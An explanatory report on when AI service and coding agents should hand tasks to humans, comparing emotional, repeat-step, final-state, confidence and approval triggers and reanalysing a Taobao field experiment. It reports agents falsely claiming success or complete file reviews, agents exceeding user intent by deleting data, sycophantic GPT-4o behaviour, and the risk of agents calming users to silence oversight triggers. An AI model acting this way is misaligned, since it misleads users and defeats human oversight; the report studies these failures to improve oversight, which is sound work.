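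The reward doesn't measure whether the user's problem is solved. This matters most in scenarios where the user is upset about the model's own mistake, in which Qwen3-8B improved from −35.9 to +15.6. A simulated user may well stay angry until the model offers a proper remedy, but the scoring doesn't check whether the model delivers it, so promising a refund could score as well as paying it.

### Silencing the alarm

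An agent trained this way might keep an emotional trigger from firing without fixing the user's problem. Neither team tested for this, so it is an inference from how the rewards work. In the jacket chat, the agent might answer the second complaint with a warm apology and a promise to look into it. The customer would relax, the frustration score would stay below 0.6, and no worker would call the courier.

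Precision and alert counts could hide the problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks with 100 failures, the emotional trigger caught 40 failures and raised 45 false alerts. Suppose a new agent halves the visible anger in every kind of chat but fails just as often. The trigger now catches 20 failures and raises about 22 false alerts. Precision is still about 47%, and the number of alerts has halved, which a manager could easily mistake for better service. Recall has dropped from 40% to 20%, but the company would have to check the tasks separately to find that out.

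Calming users is sometimes legitimate. If the agent is about to solve the problem, a calmer customer means one fewer false alert, and for someone in distress, feeling better has value in itself. A developer could test whether training an agent to calm users also hides its failures by giving the agent the same tasks before and after training, including some that are impossible to complete, and counting how often its failures reach a human. If they reach one less often after training, the training has made user emotion a less effective trigger for oversight. Vendors that charge for every chat their agent resolves have little financial reason to run this test.

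### Letting people ask

The most direct remedy for faked anger is to connect anyone who asks to a human. If a polite request works as quickly as swearing, G falls to zero and calm customers have no reason to fake anger, so the anger that remains is more likely to be real.

Access to a human should also reduce customers' frustration and anger. Gizmodo reports a poll, commissioned by a company that sells call-tracking software, in which 52% of consumers said they feel frustrated and 18% angry when a company offers no human at all. QUT (2022), an Australian university, summarises a study by Yu-Shan Huang and Paula Dootson on chatbots that fail. Customers were more likely to become aggressive if they learned that a human was available only after the failure rather than early on. The effect reversed among customers who felt highly involved in the conversation, perhaps because they wondered why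 the company hadn't given them a human in the first place.

The drawback is that too many customers may ask for a worker. In a survey described in The Conversation, 90% of respondents wanted a live agent from the start. If 900 of the jacket shop's 1,000 customers got a worker on request, including all 180 who needed one, the shop would gain nothing, because the workers' time would cost £3,600 and the rescues would be worth the same amount.

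A short queue would help, because customers who need a person more are more willing to wait for one. A customer with a simple question will often take the agent's answer instead of waiting five minutes, while a customer whose jacket is missing will probably wait. But waiting is harder for people with little time or patience, who may need help just as much.

Some people won't ask for a human even when they can. In *Should This Call Be AI or Human?*, a survey by Answering Service Care, which sells human call answering, only 40% said they would request a transfer if an AI failed them on something serious. An emotional trigger can still be useful for the rest, provided it leads to the same offer and the same queue as a request, so that customers who swear gain no advantage over those who ask.

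Checking the outcome protects against both a user who fakes anger and an agent that calms the user without fixing the problem, as long as the check uses evidence that neither controls. For example, neither a customer's pretended fury nor an agent's apology can change a courier's record of where a parcel went. Repetition counts and agents' own reports don't meet this condition, because anyone can repeat a question three times to trigger a rule, and agents sometimes misreport their work.

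When a user may be suicidal, there is usually no record to check, and waiting in a queue could be dangerous. Faking is also a much smaller worry. At the earlier threshold of 0.1%, a review is worthwhile even if 99 of every 100 alerts are fake. The greater danger is that the person tells no one, and being able to reach a human doesn't help someone who is afraid of what that human will do. A company could reduce this fear by saying exactly who will read a conversation and whom they might contact, and by letting adult users choose that contact, as Trusted Contact does. An experiment could test whether people would then disclose more.

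## Tests of triggers based on outcomes, risk and uncertainty

Outcome-based triggers work at different points in a task. Software can count failed steps while the agent works, ask the agent how confident it is, stop it before a risky action, compare the result with the goal, or check whether the customer comes back. Wang and colleagues compared one such trigger with an emotional one on live Taobao chats, but most researchers have tested outcome-based triggers separately, usually on benchmark tasks.

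### Counting failed and repeated steps

The simplest of these triggers counts repeated requests by the user or repeated actions by the agent. *SCOPE* contains a rule that a handover is warranted once the user has raised the same unresolved problem three times. Rephrasing the request or reporting that a suggested fix didn't work counts, but adding a new requirement doesn't. In the jacket chat, "No. Where is it." would be the third time, so this rule would fire no earlier than the emotional trigger, whereas a rule that needed only two requests would fire earlier.

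A system also has to store the count. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service agent that keeps counters from one message to the next and resets them when the subject changes. A single word such as "human" can signal a possible handover, but whether it happens depends on fixed rules based on the counters.

Counting the agent's actions can reveal a problem before the user has to repeat anything. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a checker for coding agents that looks for a command that keeps failing in the same way, or for files the agent keeps rereading without making an edit. It applies fixed rules to the record of the agent's work, so it doesn't need a language model. For agents that operate a computer screen, *CANDID* (2026) flags a possible loop when the next action would be the third similar one within a short window. It then asks the model to confirm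 that it is stuck, because an agent may have a good reason to repeat itself, such as waiting for a slow page. Both systems first try to get the agent out of the loop, and a company could bring in a human worker if that fails.

Loops are common enough to be worth detecting, but they account for only some failures. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted how often agents made at least three identical tool calls in a row. One model did so in 12.4% of its test runs, often just before giving up. Another model tended to get stuck on the same plan, which a count of identical actions could miss. An agent can also fail without any step going wrong, for example by never issuing the refund it promised.

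### Checking the result against the goal

A final-state check uses records instead of the conversation. If the agent tells a customer that it has sent a refund, software checks the payment system and sends the case to a worker if the refund isn't there.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents report success after failing. Agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 simulated customer service conversations on tau2-bench, a benchmark that compares the final state of a company's database with the correct one. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail tasks, the agent told the customer that it had done what they asked. This happened in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. That suggests independent checks discourage false reports, but the telecom tasks may have differed in other ways.

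Advani tested how well five language models from 2025 or earlier could read a conversation and judge whether the agent had succeeded. The test measured how often each model ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one. The best model did so 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. A much simpler classifier based on word patterns scored about 83% on tasks it hadn't trained on.

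When Advani flagged the most suspicious tenth of conversations, the simple classifier found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The best language model found only 13%, but the comparison is unfair because the published figures imply that false successes made up nearly half of the language model's test set and only about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect language model could have found only about 22% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of its set. The classifier was still better on the ranking scores, which this difference doesn't affect, but its lead was smaller than the 72% and 13% figures suggest.

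A final-state check avoids judging the agent's words, but it doesn't work for tasks like writing a cover letter, where nobody can define the correct result. For those tasks, software can still check whether the agent did the work it reported. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models sets of files to review and recorded which files they opened. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. This check finds skipped work, but it can't detect a poor review by an agent that opened every file.

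The definition of failure also affects how many cases reach a human. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that reviews of a customer support agent in its first weeks of use found errors in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations (12%). A separate assessment found critical errors in only 0.7% of 722 conversation segments. A trigger that fired on any error could therefore create many times more work than one that fired only on critical errors.

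Final-state checks come late because the agent has to finish first. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) measured the work needed after a coding agent misreported what it had done. Correcting the problem took an average of 4.29 user messages and 12.71 minutes of the agent's time, although half of the cases took under six minutes. In one case, the user asked why the number of pending tasks had jumped from 6 to 14, and the agent found that the right number was 10. A shop that checks its payment records every night can still easily fix a missing refund, but it can't recover an email that the agent sent to the wrong customer.

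### Asking the agent how sure it is

An uncertainty trigger can fire before there is a result. The agent estimates its chance of success, and the system hands the task to a human if the estimate is below a threshold. For example, if a worker costs £4 and an error costs £20, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule says the agent should go ahead only if it is at least 80% confident.

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that it often isn't. They had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks. A second copy of each model then examined the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

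| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Software can correct overconfidence by scaling the estimates down. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the average gap between its confidence and its success rate almost disappeared. But rescaling doesn't show which tasks need a human. GPT-5.2-Codex gave a correct solution a higher estimate than a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If an agent succeeds on 35% of its tasks and gives them all the same estimate, the rule sends either all of them to a worker or none.

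Asking for an estimate during the task didn't solve this. Confidence usually fell as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude worked, but by about as much on the tasks they completed as on those they failed. Telling the second copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate helped more, reducing the share of failed solutions given an estimate of 70% or more from 72% to 45%. Confidence also depends on the agent's tools. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search systematically made agents overconfident, so a correction that works for one kind of task may not work for another.

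Developers can also train agents to give better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked a small model for its confidence at every step of a task and rewarded it according to the final outcome:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and Y is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that is 90% confident and fails gets a reward of 0.19, while one that is 20% confident and fails gets 0.96. The agent gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. On simulated household tasks, this kind of training cut the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to under 12. The trained agent could often identify from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was much worse at detecting when one attempt at a task was going worse than another. A trigger based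 on its confidence would therefore be better for sending hard tasks straight to a human than for bringing in a human when an attempt starts to go wrong.

An uncertain agent can also ask a question instead of handing over the whole task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 coding and database tasks. The researchers removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each task and let the agents question a simulated human through a tool. Agents had to fill every gap to complete a task. With all the information provided, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved 39.3%, which was still the best result. It found 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.4 dropped from 86.0% to 17.3%, mainly because it rarely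 asked. Newer models may do better, and the researchers improved a smaller model by rewarding it for finding gaps without asking needless questions.

### Approval before risky actions

A risk trigger pauses the agent before an action that would be hard or impossible to undo, such as a large payment or a permanent deletion, until a person approves it. The trigger doesn't need to predict failure.

One option is to let the agent decide when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short scenarios about files, purchases, messages and similar tasks. When judging a proposed action, each model was less willing to go ahead if the action couldn't be undone, by 17 to 63 percentage points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference.

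The models were much less cautious when they carried out the tasks themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks, and every other model also asked less often when acting. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. When Pochampally gave three of the models written rules about when to ask, they made the right decision at least 97% of the time. A company that wants approval before every permanent deletion should therefore make that a written rule.

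Separate software can also check an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets a coding agent read files and edit its own project freely. Riskier actions go to a fast classifier, and a slower one reviews anything the first flags as doubtful. When the system blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. The system calls in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

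In Anthropic's tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

### How people treat approval requests

Asking users for approval doesn't protect them if they approve everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of the agent's requests to carry out an action. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do object when a request seems worth their attention.

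Anthropic also tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers and replacing one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting auto mode, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code. Still, the decline during sessions is similar to the one Yu and colleagues found among code reviewers.

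Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking everything in advance to stepping in when something looks wrong. This saves time, but it doesn't protect them from a harmful action that looks fine.

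People would probably pay more attention to each approval request if there were fewer of them. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible. If that figure applied to a shop's agent, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would produce about 8 requests per 1,000 actions. The estimate relies on Claude's own classifications, and some reversible actions are also expensive, so the real number would be higher.

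### Customers who come back

A customer contacting the shop again about the same problem is evidence that the first conversation failed, even if it ended politely. The trigger compares each new conversation with the customer's earlier ones and sends repeat cases straight to a worker.

It is hard to decide what counts as a repeat call. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which simulates call centres using historical records, counts anyone who calls again within 24 hours, but only half of the calls have records that identify the caller. If a shop could also identify callers in only half its calls, and 60% of customers with unsolved problems called back within a day, the trigger would catch at most 30% of failures. A longer window would catch more, but it would also include more people calling about something new. *RehearsalBench* uses repeat calls to make its simulation realistic and doesn't test them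 as a trigger, so it doesn't show how many repeat callers needed a different kind of help.

Repeat contact is also the slowest of these signals. A customer who expects a refund in five working days has no reason to call sooner, and one who has given up may never call.

### A pleased user and a deleted folder

In a hypothetical example, an office manager asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive. The agent finds a folder called "old scans" that nobody has opened for a year, deletes it permanently and reports that the drive now has 40 GB free. The manager replies, "Amazing, thank you!" A week later, the accountant finds that the folder contained receipts needed for a tax audit.

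| Trigger | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| Emotional | Nothing, because the manager was delighted |
| Failed or repeated steps | Nothing, because every command worked the first time |
| Final-state check | Nothing, if it only measured free space |
| Agent's confidence | Probably nothing, because the task looked easy |
| Approval before permanent deletion | Stopped the agent before it deleted the folder |
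| Repeat contact | Nothing, because the manager never came back and the accountant had never used the agent |

Approval is the only one of these triggers likely to have fired in time, and it might still have failed. The manager didn't know what was in the folder either and could easily have clicked "approve". Asking the folder's owner would have been safer, and so would moving the folder to a place where it could be restored for a month.

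Real agents have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" and deleted copies of code from a remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

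A better emotion detector wouldn't have helped the office manager, because emotions depend on what people believe has happened. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes this precise:

odds of harm after seeing a pleased user = odds of harm before × P(pleased | harm) / P(pleased | no harm)

If users can't see the harm, they are just as likely to be pleased when it has happened as when it hasn't. The fraction is then 1, so the odds of harm stay the same. Suppose 1% of deletions are wrong and 90% of users are pleased either way. Even if a detector identifies pleased users perfectly, the chance that a pleased user's deletion was wrong is still 1%.

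When the agent harms someone else, the user may never become upset. The accountant is furious, but does not express that anger in a conversation the detector analyses. The same is true of a neighbour whose parcel the agent redirects by mistake, or a colleague whose private notes it includes in a report.

### An update that users liked

Something similar happened at a much larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

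Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release and said the launch was "the wrong call".

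Thumbs-up ratings have the same weakness as emotion scores, because both depend on how a reply seems to the user at the time. Someone whose chatbot praises their plan to quit their job may be happy until their money runs out, so an emotional trigger would be unlikely to flag that conversation.

A negative user reaction can be good evidence of a problem, even though a positive one is poor evidence that everything is fine. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was one of the signals that helped the company recognise this problem after the launch.

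### When the task succeeds but the user needs help

Checks on the task can also be falsely reassuring. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) built 2,500 simulated complaints from real ones that customers posted on X. The simulated customers revealed details gradually, depending on how the agent responded. Another language model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it ran the process and how suitable the remedy was.

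Many customers accepted a solution after being handled badly. In the airline complaints, 78% of customers accepted what GPT-4o offered, but its average score was only 2.85. It scored higher on the remedy (3.26) than on personal treatment (2.65), and the other models showed the same pattern. Agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint. A trigger that checked only whether the customer had accepted an offer, or whether a voucher was sent, would have counted many of these conversations as successes.

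When Ng and colleagues gave GPT-5 clear instructions on how to handle complaints, its average score rose from 3.45 to 3.92. But a company can't write a procedure for a need it hasn't noticed. The bereaved traveller's agent may cancel the flight correctly at the first attempt, with high confidence and full approval, and the traveller may never contact the airline again. If the airline wants a person to check on the traveller, it has to pay attention to what they wrote about their father.

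## A field experiment with emotional and technical triggers side by side

An emotional trigger and a technical one ran on the same live Taobao chats, and a human took over after either kind of alert. Wang and colleagues found that chats went much worse after the emotional alerts than after the technical ones. Emotional triggers may work badly, or they may only fire in chats that are already going badly.

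### How the experiment worked

Taobao's customer service workers are remote freelancers who typically handle about three chats at once. In August 2024, Alibaba selected 647 of them and randomly assigned 302 to supervise an AI agent. The other 345 kept handling every chat themselves. The experiment ran for 17 days, and the researchers used the two weeks before it as a baseline.

The agent handled only standard problems, such as a payment that wouldn't go through. These made up about 6% of the 680,676 chats. The 302 workers monitored the agent's chats while answering the rest themselves.

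The emotional monitor checked for frustration and for doubts about who or what was answering. The technical monitor sent an alert when a request moved beyond the problems the agent could handle, such as when a customer who had asked about a payment began to dispute a refund. Supervisors took over the chat after either alert, or whenever they expected trouble, and then had to finish it.

The technical monitor doesn't check outcomes, such as whether a refund arrived, so the experiment can't show how well such a check would have worked. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often either monitor was right.

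### What happened after each kind of takeover

The most reliable result is the comparison between the two groups of workers, because the agent was randomly assigned. On the standard problems, the agent made chats 16.8% shorter but lowered ratings by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The main analysis showed no clear change in the share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days, but grouping the data by hour instead of by day showed a rise of 2.5 percentage points.

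To compare the triggers, the researchers paired each of 11,069 chats begun by the agent with a similar chat handled entirely by a worker in the other group. They matched the pairs on twelve variables, including the type of problem, the worker's past performance, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message was.

| What brought in the human | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
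| Technical alert | 4,879 | +19.1% | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Emotional alert | 954 | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Supervisor's own judgement | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (p < 0.1) | −0.524 |
| Nothing: the agent finished alone | 3,874 | −64.6% | No detectable change | −0.858 |

The researchers calculated the percentage changes in duration by analysing the logarithm of each chat's duration and multiplying the resulting coefficient by 100. This approximation is accurate only for small changes. With an exact conversion, the 40.8% increase becomes about 50%, and the 64.6% decrease becomes about 48%.

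After a technical alert, workers brought the chat up to the standard of ordinary human service, although it took longer. After an emotional alert, the results were worse on all three measures. Chats that supervisors took over on their own judgement received ratings in between. They may also have led to fewer repeat contacts than ordinary human service, but the 3.2-point difference could fairly easily be due to chance.

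Judging from the published margins of error, the 0.4 gap in ratings between emotional alerts and supervisors' own takeovers could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap of about 9 points in repeat contacts.

### Late alerts and what workers did next

According to Wang and colleagues, the results were poor because the emotional alerts came late, when customers were already very annoyed, and workers saw little hope of saving these chats and made less effort. The researchers compare this to learned helplessness, the passivity that sets in when people believe their actions make no difference.

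The first step is well supported. Emotional alerts tended to come in the later part of a chat, and the other takeovers much earlier. The published averages imply that the agent and the customer had exchanged roughly seven rounds of messages before an emotional takeover, about three before a technical one, and between three and four before a supervisor stepped in.

A more sensitive detector might not have helped much at the start of these chats. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severely negative), first messages averaged 1.73 in the emotional group, slightly calmer than the 1.84 in the technical group. Most customers in the emotional group seem to have become angry during the chat.

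A mood that fails to improve might be an earlier warning sign than anger. Yom-Tov and colleagues found that customers' initially negative mood usually improves as a human worker deals with the problem, and they suggest treating the opening mood as a baseline. A system could raise an alert when a customer is no happier after four or five messages. Wang and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

The evidence for the second step, reduced effort, is more mixed. These are the averages for what workers did after taking over, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

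| | Technical alert | Emotional alert | Supervisor's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds before each reply | 20.0 (19.6–20.4) | 21.0 (19.9–22.0) | 18.7 (17.8–19.5) |
| Messages sent | 10.0 (9.8–10.2) | 8.9 (8.5–9.4) | 9.9 (9.5–10.3) |
| Rounds with the customer | 5.5 (5.3–5.6) | 5.1 (4.8–5.4) | 5.4 (5.2–5.7) |
| Share of the chat's rounds | 65% (65–66) | 43% (42–45) | 60% (59–62) |
| Seeking information (1–3) | 1.57 (1.55–1.58) | 1.47 (1.43–1.51) | 1.60 (1.57–1.64) |
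| Offering solutions (1–3) | 1.86 (1.85–1.88) | 1.71 (1.67–1.75) | 1.86 (1.83–1.89) |
| Empathy (1–3) | 1.73 (1.72–1.75) | 1.71 (1.68–1.74) | 1.69 (1.66–1.72) |
| Took the initiative | 58% (56–59) | 44% (41–48) | 57% (54–59) |

Workers sent about 11% fewer messages after emotional alerts than after technical ones, and they took the initiative less often. But their replies were only one second slower, and the intervals for reply time and number of rounds overlap. Empathy hardly differed. The largest gap was in the worker's share of the rounds, which mostly reflects the late takeover. If the agent has already used seven rounds, then regardless of the worker's effort, five more from the worker will be a smaller share of the chat than they would be after an earlier takeover.

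A language model produced the scores in the last four rows by rating the workers' messages. Its scores agreed well with those of human annotators, but it was instructed to give lower scores when a chat contained little evidence. Workers who wrote less would therefore tend to score lower on the other measures too.

Workers who do less haven't necessarily given up. They follow the same standard procedures as the agent, so after seven rounds the agent may have already asked the usual questions and offered the usual solutions. The groups also had different mixes of problems, with payment problems making up 58% of the emotional group and 41% of the technical group, and the averages aren't adjusted for this.

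Slower replies can even help. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 customer service workers who received suggested replies from an AI. When a worker answered very quickly after a bot had failed, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. Longer delays improved their mood.

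Pay may also have contributed to the gap. Alibaba paid workers by volume for the agent's chats, and Wang and colleagues mention a quality bonus only for the other chats. A worker who patiently won back a furious customer would therefore have earned no more than one who ended the chat quickly. Workers were paid the same way after technical alerts, so pay can't explain the gap by itself, but it would have made hard chats more tempting to abandon.

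### Did the emotional trigger cause the bad results?

The experiment randomized which workers had an agent, but not which chats set off which alert. In *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn that researchers can distort an experiment's results by dividing the data according to something the treatment may have affected. An alert is a clear example, because the agent's own mistakes can set it off.

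The matching can't remove this problem because it used only what was known when each chat began. An emotional alert selects chats that later went badly, while the matched chats include some that went well and some that didn't.

Suppose one chat in ten goes badly no matter who handles it, because the company has no good answer to the problem. Customers give these chats 2 stars and all others 4. If the emotional monitor flags exactly the bad chats, the flagged chats average 2 stars. The chats they are matched with began the same way, but only one in ten went badly, so those average 3.8. The flagged chats look 1.8 stars worse, even though neither the agent nor the takeover made any difference.

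The real gap was 0.93 stars, so selection could in principle explain all of it. The published figures aren't enough to tell how much it explains. However, the four rating differences, weighted by the number of chats, average about −0.45, close to the −0.41 from the randomised comparison. The matching therefore seems to get the total about right, but it may not divide that total correctly between the groups. If selection makes the emotional group look worse than it should, it also makes the other groups look better, because it removes some of the worst chats from them.

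A more basic difficulty is that the matched chats had a human from the start, so they show what the company loses by starting with an agent. To decide whether to turn on an emotional trigger, a company needs to know what would happen if the agent carried on with an annoyed customer. The Taobao experiment has no such comparison, because every alert led to a takeover. The results could look like this even if workers rescued many customers who would otherwise have given one star.

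Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that a rescue "may not be effective at all" when customers have strong negative feelings. But the experiment shows only that these rescues didn't match ordinary human service.

The ratings are also incomplete and may not be representative. Only 23% of the chats in the emotional comparison (446 of 1,908) received one, though this was higher than the 15–17% in the other three comparisons. If the human-handled matches had the usual response rate, about 30% of the customers whose chats triggered emotional alerts must have left a rating. Angry customers were probably more eager to give their opinion, and those whom a worker had satisfied may have been less likely to leave a rating.

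Each rating also covers the whole chat, including the agent's part. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues found in *Blame the Bot* that angry customers were less satisfied with a chatbot when it seemed more human, because it raised their expectations and then disappointed them. In the one Taobao chat that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the agent calls the customer "Dear" and says it is "deeply sorry", much as the human worker does later. Some of the low ratings may therefore reflect customers' opinions of the agent, which a worker could do little to change. The rise in repeat contacts is better evidence that problems remained unsolved because it doesn't depend on who chose to leave a rating, though selection affects it too.

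### Unhappy customers whom nobody flagged

Ratings fell almost as much in the chats that nobody escalated (0.858) as in those with an emotional alert (0.928). Because there were four times as many unescalated chats, they account for about two-thirds of the overall drop in ratings, while the chats with an emotional alert account for less than a fifth.

Selection can't easily explain these low ratings, because it should have raised them. Neither the monitors nor the supervisor had a reason to step in, so these chats should have been among the smoothest, yet customers rated them much lower than similar chats with a human.

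Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's way of communicating, since customers were no more likely to come back than those who had dealt with a human. That is plausible, but some customers may have given up on an unsolved problem without coming back. The chats were also about half as long, which could mean that the agent was efficient or that people left early.

Either way, many customers seem to have been dissatisfied without showing it clearly enough to set off an alert, which is the mildest form of quiet distress. The emotional monitor shouldn't necessarily have flagged them. If a customer's payment went through but they found the agent cold, bringing in a worker would cost money and solve nothing. To find out how many needed help, Taobao could contact a random sample the next day and ask whether the problem was fixed.

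### What angry customers cost the staff

An emotional alert also gives a worker an unusually demanding customer. Yom-Tov and Rafaeli (2022), in *Integrating Emotional Load into Service Operations*, call this emotional load and model it on a standard formula for workload:

workload = customers arriving per hour × average hours needed for each

For emotional load, the first term is the number of emotionally demanding events per hour, and the second is the effort each one takes. In contact-centre chats, one additional negative word in a customer's sentence lengthened the worker's response time by 19.7%. Negative customers took 15.7 minutes to handle, compared with 7.6 for positive ones. At ten customers an hour, that would keep about 2.6 workers busy if the customers were negative and 1.3 if they were positive.

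This affects the threshold rule. An angry chat might cost the jacket shop about £8 of a worker's time instead of £4. At that cost, an emotional alert alone wouldn't justify a handover, as in the earlier example with two triggers.

Customer emotion and workload can also reinforce each other. *Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?* (Altman, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2021) found that slow replies made customers more negative, and that negative customers made workers slower. It compared messages within the same request so that difficult cases wouldn't distort the result. Workers also wrote longer messages to negative customers and needed more of them, so anger increased the work they put in, which is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. One possible reason is that these workers had dealt with the customer all along, whereas Taobao's workers took over chats that had already gone badly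 with an AI agent.

Workers may also come to ignore emotion alerts. In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people at a Chinese power company's call centre, where software labelled callers' emotions during the call. One worker said the software judged by volume and often mistook a normal voice for a bad attitude. Most said they ignored the labels and could easily hear how a caller felt, though the researchers had no usage records to confirm that the labels went unused. On Taobao, workers couldn't ignore an alert because they were already responsible for the chat.

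Escalation may change workers' jobs as a whole. In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), the labour researcher Sean O'Brady says that AI now handles the simple calls, leaving workers with the complicated ones that make customers angry. O'Brady reports that many workers are on medication and more are taking stress leave, but gives no figures. Close monitoring and fear of dismissal add to the strain.

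Specialists trained to take all the emotional handovers might spot trouble earlier, but they would deal with angry people all day, and Lu doubts that many would want the job. Mixed roles had a benefit on Taobao, where the workers who supervised the agent switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves, and their ratings on those chats rose by 0.091.

### An experiment that would settle it

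Later field research doesn't seem to have repeated the comparison of triggers. Lin, Lan and Fu (2025), in *Reactive Oversight vs. Informed Reliance*, ran a randomised experiment on another large shopping platform, but they compared ways for people and AI to work together, not reasons for bringing a person in. Service quality was higher under informed reliance, especially for complex problems.

A decisive trial would use the random split suggested earlier for frustration detectors, but with both the emotional and technical monitors running on every chat. Half of the chats that each monitor flagged would go to a worker, and the rest would stay with the agent. Anyone who asked for a human would still get one. The two halves would have gone equally badly before the alert, so any later difference would come from the transfer. The researchers would have to count each chat in the half it started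 in, even if the customer later asked for a worker, or the selection problem would return.

Three additions would answer the other open questions:

- **Unflagged chats.** Transferring a small random share of these would show whether the quietly dissatisfied customers benefit from a human.
- **Timing.** Each chat would get a low or a high emotional threshold at random when it began. The researchers would compare all the chats under each threshold, including those that never set off an alert.
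- **Discouragement.** Half of the workers taking over after an emotional alert would see a "frustrated customer" label, and half would see only the conversation. If the label alone reduced effort, the company could simply remove it.

Repeat contact would be a good main outcome, because the company can measure it for every customer. The trial should also record the worker's time and, where possible, check whether the problem was fixed. To measure satisfaction, surveying a random sample and following up with people who don't reply would be better than relying on volunteers. Transfers also take workers away from other customers, so the company should transfer a larger share of alerts to some groups of workers than to others and measure waiting times in each group.

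Alibaba could easily run such a trial. Across all Taobao chats, 43% of customers come back about the same problem. If the rate is similar after emotional alerts, the trial would need about 1,070 chats in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. The 302 workers with an agent received 972 emotional alerts in 17 days, so all 647 workers would receive about 2,100 in the same time, which is almost exactly enough. Detecting a 3-point difference would take four times as many chats.

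The trigger could have a statistically clear effect and still not justify its cost. If transferring 1,000 flagged chats prevented 60 repeat contacts and each transfer cost £4, the company would pay about £67 per repeat contact prevented. The trigger would then need other benefits to justify that cost, such as retaining customers who would have left.

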